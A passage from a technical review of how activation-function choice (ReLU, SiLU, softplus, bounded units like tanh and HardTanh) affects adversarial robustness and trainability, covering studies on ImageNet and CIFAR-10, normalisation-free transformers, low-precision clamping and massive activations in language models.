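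Adversarially trained networks can still mask gradients, as the MNIST networks with capped ReLU did. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks and found masking in some. One large network, trained with a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently, had a robust accuracy of 71.08 per cent under 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63 per cent under a stronger set of attacks. Most differences between activation functions are smaller than that gap, so a comparison under AutoAttack deserves much more weight than one under FGSM.

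### A smooth slope on ImageNet

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that ReLU's kink weakens adversarial training. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so a unit at z = −0.01 passes back no gradient, even though a tiny change to the input could switch it on. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights, so a misleading gradient can harm both steps.

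To test this, they kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but replaced its slope during backpropagation with

1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰ᶻ)

The replacement slope is that of log(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, a softplus function that closely approximates ReLU. At z = −0.01 it is 0.475, while ReLU's slope is 0.

"Smooth Adversarial Training" trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack from a random starting point, with a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at the same budget. The ordinary ReLU network reached 33.0 per cent robust accuracy. The other three networks replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth approximation when computing gradients during training. Using the smooth slope only to find attacks raised robust accuracy to 34.5 per cent, using it only to update the weights raised it to 35.8 per cent, and using it for both raised it to 36.9 per cent. All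 four finished networks used plain ReLU, with the same range and slopes, so the 3.9-point gain came entirely from better training.

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU altogether. The table gives robust accuracy in the same test.

| Function | Formula | Upper limit | Largest slope | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | none | 1 | 33.0% |
| Softplus, α = 10 | log(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10 | none | 1 | 38.7% |
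| SmoothReLU | z − log(αz + 1)/α above zero, 0 below | none | 1 | 40.3% |
| ELU | z above zero, eᶻ − 1 below | none | 1 | 41.1% |
| SiLU, or Swish | z · σ(z) | none | 1.10 | 42.3% |

None of these functions has an upper limit. SiLU did best, although its slope peaks near z = 2.4 at slightly above 1, which is ReLU's maximum. Its advantage over ReLU therefore cannot come from a lower ceiling or a gentler maximum slope. SiLU also raised accuracy on ordinary images from 68.8 to 69.7 per cent.

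ELU and SiLU differ from ReLU both at the kink and for negative inputs. SmoothReLU separates the two effects because it outputs zero for every negative input, like ReLU, and it still gained 7.3 points.

Comparing ELU with a variant called CELU holds the output range fixed. Below zero, ELU is α(eᶻ − 1) and CELU is α(eᶻ/ᵅ − 1), and both have a lower bound of −α and no upper bound. The two are identical at α = 1, but at α = 2 ELU's slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero, while CELU's is continuous. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU and 0.5 points with CELU. The shared range can't explain this difference. Xie and colleagues attribute it to smoothness, though part of it may come from ELU's slope just below zero, which is twice CELU's.

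Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for these gains. As PGD took more steps against the SiLU network, accuracy fell from 48.7 per cent at five steps and levelled off at 42.3 per cent. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and a budget of 16 defeated the network completely. A smooth slope also helps an attacker. When Xie and colleagues used one in a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. If the PGD results are wrong for any of the networks, they probably overstate the robustness of the ReLU ones.

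### Smaller effects on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of smooth functions is smaller and less consistent. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, and their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 points higher.

Gowal and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. They used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, in this case ten times the basic number. They trained it against ten-step PGD attacks, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier. They tested it with two attacks from AutoAttack and a third that targets each wrong class in turn. The attack budget was 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10.

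| Function | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope below zero and still has a kink, yet it did slightly better than three of the smooth functions on CIFAR-10 alone. SiLU came first in both columns, by 0.6 and 1.1 points (the paper's text gives the first gain as 0.8), but the order of the other functions changed. Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoothness doesn't necessarily improve robustness and that "ReLU remains a good choice".

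SiLU's lead is only a few times the random variation, which was about ±0.23 points across ten ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The comparison also slightly favours the alternatives to ReLU, because each of their figures comes from the better of two networks, chosen on separate validation images, while the ReLU figure summarises all ten.

The attack used in training may explain part of the difference from ImageNet, but not all of it. If a smooth slope mainly strengthens a one-step attack, a ten-step attack leaves less to gain. However, on ImageNet, a second attack step improved the ReLU network by only 0.6 points, and most of the gain from smoother slopes came from the weight updates. SiLU also lost to ReLU in the CIFAR-10 test by Xie and colleagues, which used a one-step attack.

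### Activation functions with learned shapes

In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) let training adjust the shape of the activation function. To decide which features of the shape should be adjustable, they first varied six families of functions in networks without adversarial training. They tested these networks with weak attacks (four steps of PGD and a random search limited to 1,000 queries) because strong attacks would have reduced every network's accuracy to zero.

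Positive outputs for negative inputs and a sharp but finite bend near zero were both associated with higher robustness. Two of the families changed only the response to positive inputs, one through its slope and the other through its curvature. Neither showed a clear, consistent trend, and Dai and colleagues concluded that a unit's response to positive inputs matters less. This conclusion is relevant to ReLU's lack of an upper limit, which concerns only positive inputs. The result is only suggestive, though, because the attacks were weak and the next layer's weights can cancel a change of slope.

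They combined the two helpful features in a function called PSSiLU:

z · (σ(αz) − β) / (1 − β)

The parameter α sets how sharply the curve bends, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the response to negative inputs. With β = 0.3, an input of −10 gives an output of about 4.3. PSSiLU's output grows without bound for both large positive and large negative inputs.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six million synthetic images. The network is the same size as the one Gowal and colleagues used. PSSiLU adds only two learned parameters to its roughly 36 million weights, because all units share them.

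| Function | Learned parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | none | 49.14% |
| SiLU | none | 55.10% |
| ReLU | none | 59.27% |
| SiLU with adjustable bend | α | 60.37% |
| Softplus with adjustable bend | α | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | α and β | 61.96% |

PSSiLU beat ReLU by 2.7 points here and by 4.5 points in a ResNet-18. PSSiLU has fewer bounds than ReLU, so such a gain evidently doesn't require an upper bound.

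Fixed SiLU lost to ReLU by more than four points, although it had won by about one in the tests by Gowal and colleagues with the same size of network. The training data and other details of training must matter a great deal. The effect of α points the same way, because for SiLU

z · σ(αz) = (1/α) × (αz) · σ(αz)

The right-hand side is an ordinary SiLU with its incoming weights and bias multiplied by α and its outgoing weights divided by α. As with the height of a cap, changing α doesn't change which functions a network can represent. The 5.3-point difference between fixed and adjustable SiLU must therefore come from differences in training, including where the weights start and how weight decay penalises them. When Gowal and colleagues removed weight decay from the adversarial training of their ReLU network, robust accuracy fell by 5.1 points.

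### The sharpness of the bend

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (March 2026), Yu, Su and Zhu tried to find the best sharpness for an activation function f. They measured sharpness by the largest absolute value of the second derivative f″, the rate at which the slope of f changes. This value is infinite for ReLU, because the slope jumps. It is α/4 for softplus, log(1 + eᵅᶻ)/α, and α/2 for SiLU with an adjustable bend, both at z = 0.

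Yu and colleagues varied α from 1 to 50 in these two functions and in a third built from them, whose largest second derivative is α. The three functions gave quite different robust accuracies at the same α, but their curves nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), two network designs and three methods of adversarial training. All these tests used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

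The table compares functions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Function | Largest second derivative | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

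Softplus with α = 28 is unbounded, like ReLU, and never differs from it by more than 0.025, yet it beat ReLU by 3.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance. But three separate runs at α = 7 agreed to within 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The proposed mechanism concerns how the loss bends as the weights change. Take a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, and a weight that connects input xⱼ to a neuron with pre-activation z and output weight v. The second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

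(v f′(z) xⱼ)² + (output − target) · v f″(z) xⱼ²

A large second derivative in the activation function can make the loss bend sharply as a weight changes. Earlier research had linked minima where the loss bends sharply to poorer performance on new data, including adversarial data. Yu and colleagues measured the typical size of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights across a ResNet-18 and found it smallest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

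They took these measurements in networks without adversarial training, so the link to robust accuracy is indirect. The formula fits the increase above 10 but doesn't predict the increase they also found below 4. They point to near-linear units as the explanation for the latter, since these limit what a network can learn, and accuracy on ordinary images also fell in that range.

The largest second derivative also leaves much of the variation in robust accuracy unexplained. GELU and ELU have similar values, 0.80 and 1.0, but their robust accuracies differ by 8.6 points. On ImageNet, SiLU did best among the functions Xie and colleagues tried, with a value of only 0.5. The rescaling identity is another reason for doubt, because it turns a SiLU with a value of 0.5 into one with a value of 7 without changing what the network computes. The range from 4 to 10 probably reflects the usual scale of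 pre-activations in these networks, and a network with a different scale might have a different optimum.

### Bounded units after adversarial training

Most of the functions tested with adversarial training have no upper limit, so the tests show little about how output range matters. *RCR-AF* (July 2025) is an exception. It proposes a smooth unit with adjustable limits, using the formula log(1 + e⁻ᵅᶻ)/α + z, which is equivalent to softplus. The unit first clips z to between −γ/α and γ/α, which bounds the output.

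The theoretical argument for the clip uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Tighter clipping lowers an upper bound on this complexity, and lower complexity usually means a smaller gap between performance on training data and new data. The bound decreases steadily as α rises with γ fixed, but in the experiments, accuracy on ordinary images began to fall once α exceeded 50.

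In the adversarial training experiments, γ stayed at about 66.7 while α varied from 5 to 50. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did best at α = 36, with 51.96 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82 per cent for ReLU. At that setting, the unit behaves almost exactly like a ReLU capped at 1.85. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the cap affects about 3 per cent of them.

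The gain of 2.1 points can't be credited to the cap, because raising α lowers the cap and sharpens the bend at the same time. At α = 36 the largest second derivative is 9, which is inside the range that three of the same four researchers later found best. In their 2026 paper, softplus without any clipping beat ReLU by 3.2 points. The two papers used different training methods, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but the later result shows that softplus can beat ReLU without a cap. Varying γ with α fixed would isolate the cap's effect, but *RCR-AF* leaves that experiment to future work. The selection of results also complicates the comparison behind the 2.1-point gain, because the ReLU figure is the best of three runs, while the figure for the new unit is the peak of a series of single runs.

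In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues tested eleven activation functions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One was HardTanh, a simple bounded function that equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that interval. They trained the networks on PGD examples and noisy images, and measured robust accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The table gives results for five of the eleven functions under two schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

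| Function | Ordinary images, fixed rate | FGSM, fixed rate | Ordinary images, falling rate | FGSM, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.08% | 67.96% | 80.90% | 50.67% |
| HardTanh | 72.56% | 58.54% | 69.22% | 47.55% |
| CELU | 82.61% | 42.02% | 77.85% | 57.64% |
| Softplus | 79.39% | 49.72% | 74.92% | 58.86% |
| SiLU | 81.72% | 38.85% | 80.67% | 45.45% |

Dang and colleagues concluded that ReLU was still the best choice for combining accuracy on ordinary images with robustness. HardTanh did worse than ReLU on both measures under both schedules, which counts against the idea that bounding the activation helps.

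However, the test is too weak to settle the ranking. FGSM takes only one step, and Dang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images to disrupt the attack's perturbation. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack budget. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of each image, but plain FGSM doesn't do this.

The results also vary too much to rank the functions. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved ReLU's score by 17 points and reversed its ranking relative to Softplus and CELU. The paper also reports separate ReLU results of 65.41 and 55.95 per cent for what appear to be the same two settings, and these differ from the results in the table by 2.5 and 5.3 points.

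In a further experiment with shorter training, HardTanh did beat ReLU under attack, with an accuracy of 59.09 per cent to ReLU's 49.88. But HardTanh's accuracy on ordinary images was only 59.18 per cent. The attack lowered it by less than a tenth of a point, which looks more like a failure of the attack than robustness in the network. With more PGD steps in training, HardTanh's lead under attack fell to less than one point, and its accuracy on ordinary images remained more than 13 points below ReLU's.

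### Activation choice compared with data, size and training

Gowal and colleagues changed one design choice at a time from the same baseline, so their results show how much the activation function matters relative to other choices. The table gives the percentage-point change in robust accuracy from the ReLU network trained in the standard way.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
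| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| ELU instead of ReLU | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Averaging the weights over recent training steps | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| 46 layers and twice the width | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| One attack step in training instead of ten | −17.3 | −16.6 |

Adding the extra images to the standard ReLU network's training data gained 7.6 points, more than twelve times the gain from SiLU on CIFAR-10 alone. SiLU's gain was about the same as the 0.7 points from randomly turning some training images grey. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the roughly 50 points that the standard network keeps.

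The gains of three to five points from learned or carefully tuned curves are larger and compare well with those from a bigger network. On ImageNet, the activation function mattered even more. Tripling the depth of the ReLU network raised robust accuracy from 33.0 to 39.4 per cent, while switching the original network to SiLU raised it to 42.3 per cent. Doing both raised it to 46.0 per cent. Enlarging the images from 224 to 380 pixels wide also added 3.9 points with ReLU and 1.8 with SiLU, although by the εmn argument, more inputs should help the attacker. This agrees with the earlier finding that adversarial training can make vulnerability independent of image size.

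Public rankings give some observational evidence. RobustBench ranks more than 120 models, mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and also takes account of adaptive attacks that lower a model's score. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, lists only three entries from the RobustBench CIFAR-10 ranking with a budget of 8/255. The best result it listed in 2026 was 71.1 per cent, from a 2023 model, but the current record may be higher because the tracker covers so few entries. All three are Wide ResNets with 70 layers and sixteen times the basic width.

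Two earlier entries used activation functions with no upper limit. Gowal and colleagues set a record of 65.88 per cent robust accuracy in 2020 with a network of that size and SiLU units. Dai and colleagues led the category for their smaller network in 2021 with 61.96 per cent and PSSiLU. Unbounded units were therefore compatible with the best robust accuracy then on record. The rankings can't show that SiLU or PSSiLU caused these results, because both networks also benefited from extra data, and the 2020 record holder from greater size and weight averaging as well.

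## Whether deep networks can now be trained with bounded units

ReLU replaced bounded units because it was easier to train, and attempts to return to bounded units have often gone badly. Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't get deep RBF networks to fit their training data, and networks of ReLUs with very low caps underfit even on MNIST. But gradients vanish because a product of slopes and weights shrinks, and removing the upper limit on activations is only one way to prevent that. Careful initialisation, normalisation layers and residual connections can also prevent it in networks with bounded units. Kurakin and colleagues trained a tanh network that was only three percentage points less accurate than its ReLU counterpart on ordinary ImageNet images.

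### Three remedies for vanishing gradients

Initialisation sets the size of the random starting weights. Once the slopes of the units are included, the factor that Glorot and Bengio derived for each step back through a layer becomes

χ = (layer width × variance of the weights) × (average squared slope of the units)

The average squared gradient changes by a factor of χᴸ over L layers, so the aim is to start with χ = 1. About half of the units in a new ReLU network are off, which makes the average squared slope ½, so the first bracket has to be 2. Tanh units with small pre-activations have slopes close to 1, so the first bracket needs to be only slightly above 1.

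A normalisation layer subtracts the mean from a group of values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalisation computes these statistics across many training examples, while layer normalisation computes them across the channels of a single example or token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). Normalising before a tanh keeps most units out of its flat tails. If pre-activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, only 8 per cent lie between −1 and 1, where tanh's slope is at least 0.42. With a standard deviation of 1, 68 per cent do. Hochreiter described how larger weights push a sigmoid further into saturation. Normalisation also removes this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten no longer changes what reaches the units.

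A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x):

y = x + F(x), with slope 1 + F′(x)

Suppose F is nearly saturated and has a slope of 0.05. Ten such blocks without residual connections pass back 0.05¹⁰ of the gradient, about a ten-trillionth. With the connections, the factor is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. Even if every F is flat, the factor is 1. But the connection carries the gradient past a saturated block, not into it, so the weights inside that block still learn slowly.

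All three remedies preserve the input gradient as well as the weight gradient, so they also help attackers. They make bounded units trainable but no less responsive to small input changes.

### Two hundred layers of tanh

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) showed in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* that initialisation alone can be enough to make deep networks with bounded units trainable. Ganguli had also worked on the saturated networks that FGSM failed to fool, but the initialisation in this paper was meant to keep neurons out of saturation.

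The condition χ = 1 controls only an average, so a network can satisfy it while stretching signals strongly in a few directions and shrinking them almost to nothing in the rest. The singular values of the matrix of slopes from input to output measure this stretching. Pennington and colleagues looked for networks in which all the singular values are close to 1, a property called dynamical isometry. In these networks, an error signal keeps nearly the same size as it travels backward, whatever its direction.

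Random Gaussian weights can't achieve this in a deep network. Orthogonal weight matrices, which stretch every direction equally, can do so with the right units. For ReLU and for HardTanh, which is flat outside −1 to 1, Pennington and colleagues derived the largest squared singular value. At χ = 1 and large depth L, it is approximately

e × L × (1 − p) / p

where e is 2.718 and p is the share of neurons on the sloped part of the function. For ReLU, p is always ½, so at 200 layers the largest singular value is about 23. For HardTanh, smaller starting weights make the pre-activations smaller and bring p closer to 1. If 99.5 per cent of the neurons are on the slope, the largest singular value at 200 layers is only about 1.6.

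The experiments testing the theory used fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 with tanh and ReLU, orthogonal and Gaussian weights, and four optimisers. All the networks started with χ = 1, and each combination had its own tuned learning rate. The orthogonal tanh networks with the smaller starting weights learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. For these tanh networks, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected learning speed much more than the choice of optimiser. The number of training steps that orthogonal tanh networks needed grew only as the square root of depth.

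These results refute the claim that very deep networks need unbounded units, but they don't show that tanh is the better choice in practice. Training time was measured as the number of steps needed to reach about 25 per cent accuracy, on a task where guessing gives 10 per cent. The networks also had no convolutions or residual connections, and deep ReLU networks train well with these.

The theory also weakens the supposed conflict between trainability and stability. The largest singular value is the most a network can amplify a small change to its input, so before training, the tanh network that was easiest to train also amplified such changes least. But Pennington and colleagues ran no attacks, and the singular values spread out during training. The bounds also have little effect, because nearly all of the network's neurons start out in their linear range, where the εmn argument applies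 in full.

### A bounded function in place of normalisation

Bounded functions have recently returned in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but in a different role. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

γ × tanh(αx) + β

Training adjusts Dynamic Tanh's parameters α, γ and β. The networks kept their GELU or other unbounded activation functions, so their success doesn't show that a transformer can train with bounded ones.

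The idea came from plotting the outputs of layer normalisation against its inputs. Each token's points form a straight line, which is flatter for tokens with more widely spread values. In the deeper layers, the lines for many tokens together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99 per cent of the values lie on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, while the layer squashes a few extreme ones, such as those above 50 in a vision transformer.

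Dynamic Tanh performed about as well as normalisation in most tests. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B, reached 82.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3 per cent with layer normalisation. Four LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, had almost the same training loss and average benchmark scores with either method. However, the language models needed careful tuning of α's starting value, and in preliminary tests Dynamic Tanh did not work well as a replacement for batch normalisation in ResNets.

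Training needed the bound to remain stable. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the learned scaling, ViT-B reached 61.0 per cent accuracy and then diverged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested the effect of range more directly by clipping unbounded functions. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B with each function in place of normalisation.

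| Function | No limit | Clipped at ±1 | Clipped at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arcsinh(x) | 82.2% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| sign(x) · ln(1 + \|x\|) | 82.2% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| x | training failed | 82.2% | 82.0% |

The gains for the first two functions are small enough to be partly chance, but the third trained successfully only with the limit. A bound therefore helps training in this position. Chen and colleagues attribute this to variance, which builds up across layers unless it is limited. Their own replacement, Derf, uses the error function erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and reached 82.8 per cent.

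A fixed curve can also erase differences between large inputs. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) points out that Derf maps inputs of 10 and 100 to the same output once both are in its flat region, whereas normalisation by the root mean square preserves their ratio. Two papers propose bounded functions that behave more like normalisation. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives one that more closely matches how normalisation treats outliers, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) adjusts the input to tanh using each token's statistics, which limits how fast the variance grows with depth.

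The remaining gradient problem is growth. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how much the squared gradient grows as it passes back through an untrained transformer. Each block multiplies it by 1 plus a small term, as in the residual calculation above. With layer normalisation, the term shrinks roughly as 1/b, where b is the block's number, but with tanh-like functions it shrinks only as 1/√b. If the terms are 0.5/b and 0.5/√b, a hundred blocks multiply the squared gradient by about 11 and 6,200 respectively. Alekseev uses this difference to explain why transformers with Dynamic Tanh or Derf can be more sensitive to depth and starting weights. Starting with a smaller α reduces the growth.

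Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the result also depends on the amount of data. In a language model with 64 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss on new text by 27.3 per cent with 1 million training tokens, but raised it by 18.8 per cent with 118 million. About half of the values entering the tanh were saturated with the smaller training set, compared with 23 per cent with the larger one. Verma concludes that saturation limits what the network can memorise, which helps when data are scarce and hurts otherwise. Two of six runs with a LLaMA-style design failed to learn.

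The penalty with more data seems to conflict with the equal results that Zhu and colleagues report, but slower learning may account for some of it. Most of Verma's runs lasted only 5,000 steps. When Verma doubled the training of a model that combined Dynamic Tanh with a different form of attention, its loss fell from 4.25 to 3.38, level with the ordinary model's.

Nobody appears to have measured how Dynamic Tanh affects adversarial robustness, and there is little reason to expect a large gain from the bound itself. Layer normalisation already limits its outputs. With 768 channels, no value can exceed about 28 before the learned scaling, so Dynamic Tanh lowers an existing limit to 1. Most inputs to Dynamic Tanh also lie on the straight part of its curve, where small changes pass through.

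### Bounds for low precision and numerical stability

Engineers often bound activations for reasons unrelated to attacks. MobileNet, Google's family of small image classifiers for phones, uses ReLU6 because it suits low-precision arithmetic. The 256 levels of an 8-bit number are 0.024 apart when spread over the range from 0 to 6. If the range had to extend to 600 to fit a single large activation, the levels would be 2.4 apart, and every value between 0 and 6 would round to one of four levels.

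Some language models clamp, or limit, the values inside their gated units. SwiGLU, a common gated unit, computes two weighted sums, a and b, and outputs b · a · σ(a). When both sums are large and positive, the output is nearly a · b, so doubling them makes it four times larger, whereas a ReLU's output would only double. A footnote in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the version of SwiGLU in these two open-weight models as unconventional, partly because it includes clamping. The footnote gives no reason for the clamping, but NVIDIA's documentation page *GPT OSS* lists the limit as 7 and its purpose as numerical stability.

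The descriptions differ on where the limit applies. NVIDIA says it keeps the output between −7 and 7. According to the code documentation for LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modeling.gpt_oss*, the unit clamps the two sums before multiplying them and also adds 1 to b. With a limit of 7 on each sum, the output could then reach about 8 × 7 = 56. The unit is bounded either way, and OpenAI trained both models with it, so a clamp of this size is evidently compatible with training a large language model.

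### Random faults and chosen inputs

Bounded units have a clear advantage against faults in a computer's memory. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped bits in the stored weights of small networks, with about 100 trials at each error rate. They compared activation functions in networks with one hidden layer, on images and sound recordings. ReLU networks failed at the lowest error rates, and networks with step functions, whose output has only two possible values, withstood the highest.

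A 32-bit floating-point weight has eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. If this makes a ReLU's pre-activation huge and positive, the ReLU passes on the whole error. A step function's output can change by at most 1, and only if the pre-activation crosses the threshold. An MNIST network with 256 hidden neurons stores its weights in about 6.5 million bits, so an error rate of one in 100,000 flips about 65 of them, of which on average two are the highest exponent bit of a weight.

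An adversarial input is almost the opposite kind of disturbance. It leaves the weights alone and makes many tiny changes to the input, all chosen to push in the same direction. An attacker therefore doesn't need the kind of single enormous error whose damage a bound limits. In the earlier example of a neuron with 784 inputs, choosing the signs made the shift 28 times larger than random signs would, so an attacker can push a step function's input across the threshold from 28 times as far away.

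Bacellar and colleagues' results are good evidence for bounding units in hardware exposed to radiation or unstable voltage, but we can infer little from them about adversarial examples. They also don't cover an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

### Very large activations on ordinary text

Language models produce extreme activations without any attack. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text, and they act much like bias terms.

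These values arise in the running total that residual connections carry forward, which no activation function limits. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single channel at the input of one block. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the block's output grows roughly as the square of that value, as expected of a gated unit.

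Large activations can cause problems in practice. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, which produced infinite values and unusable gradients. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through a few of many parallel "experts". During training, the activations of one or two experts in some deep layers grew rapidly, but the training loss hardly changed, so the problem could not be detected from the loss.

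Researchers disagree about whether massive activations make a model easier to attack. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) suggests, only as an intuition, that attacks on large vision models exploit them. By contrast, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations and robustness grew together during training in several kinds of network. The table shows what happened when the team set activations to zero in a small vision transformer and a small GPT-style language model. The last column is the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack left unchanged.

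| Model | Set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | nothing | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| Vision transformer | four random activations | 71.72% | 38.75% |
| Vision transformer | four largest activations | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| Language model | nothing | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| Language model | four random activations | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Language model | four largest activations | 25.98% | 1.95% |

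Fahradyan and colleagues explain the effect through the points at which ReLUs switch on or off. If a channel has a value of 1,000 and a neuron gives it a weight of 0.1, the channel alone adds 100 to the pre-activation, so a small perturbation can't switch that neuron. They proved a version of this for networks with residual connections, but without attention or normalisation. However, a ReLU that stays on still has a slope of 1, so fewer switches don't by themselves make the output less sensitive.

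The experiment also can't distinguish a loss of robustness from general damage. Removing the largest activations cut the language model's accuracy by more than half, and a badly damaged model may change its answers easily for many reasons. A stronger test would compare models that do equally well on ordinary inputs, some trained with massive activations and some without. Even so, the results don't support the idea that very large activations are by themselves a sign of fragility.
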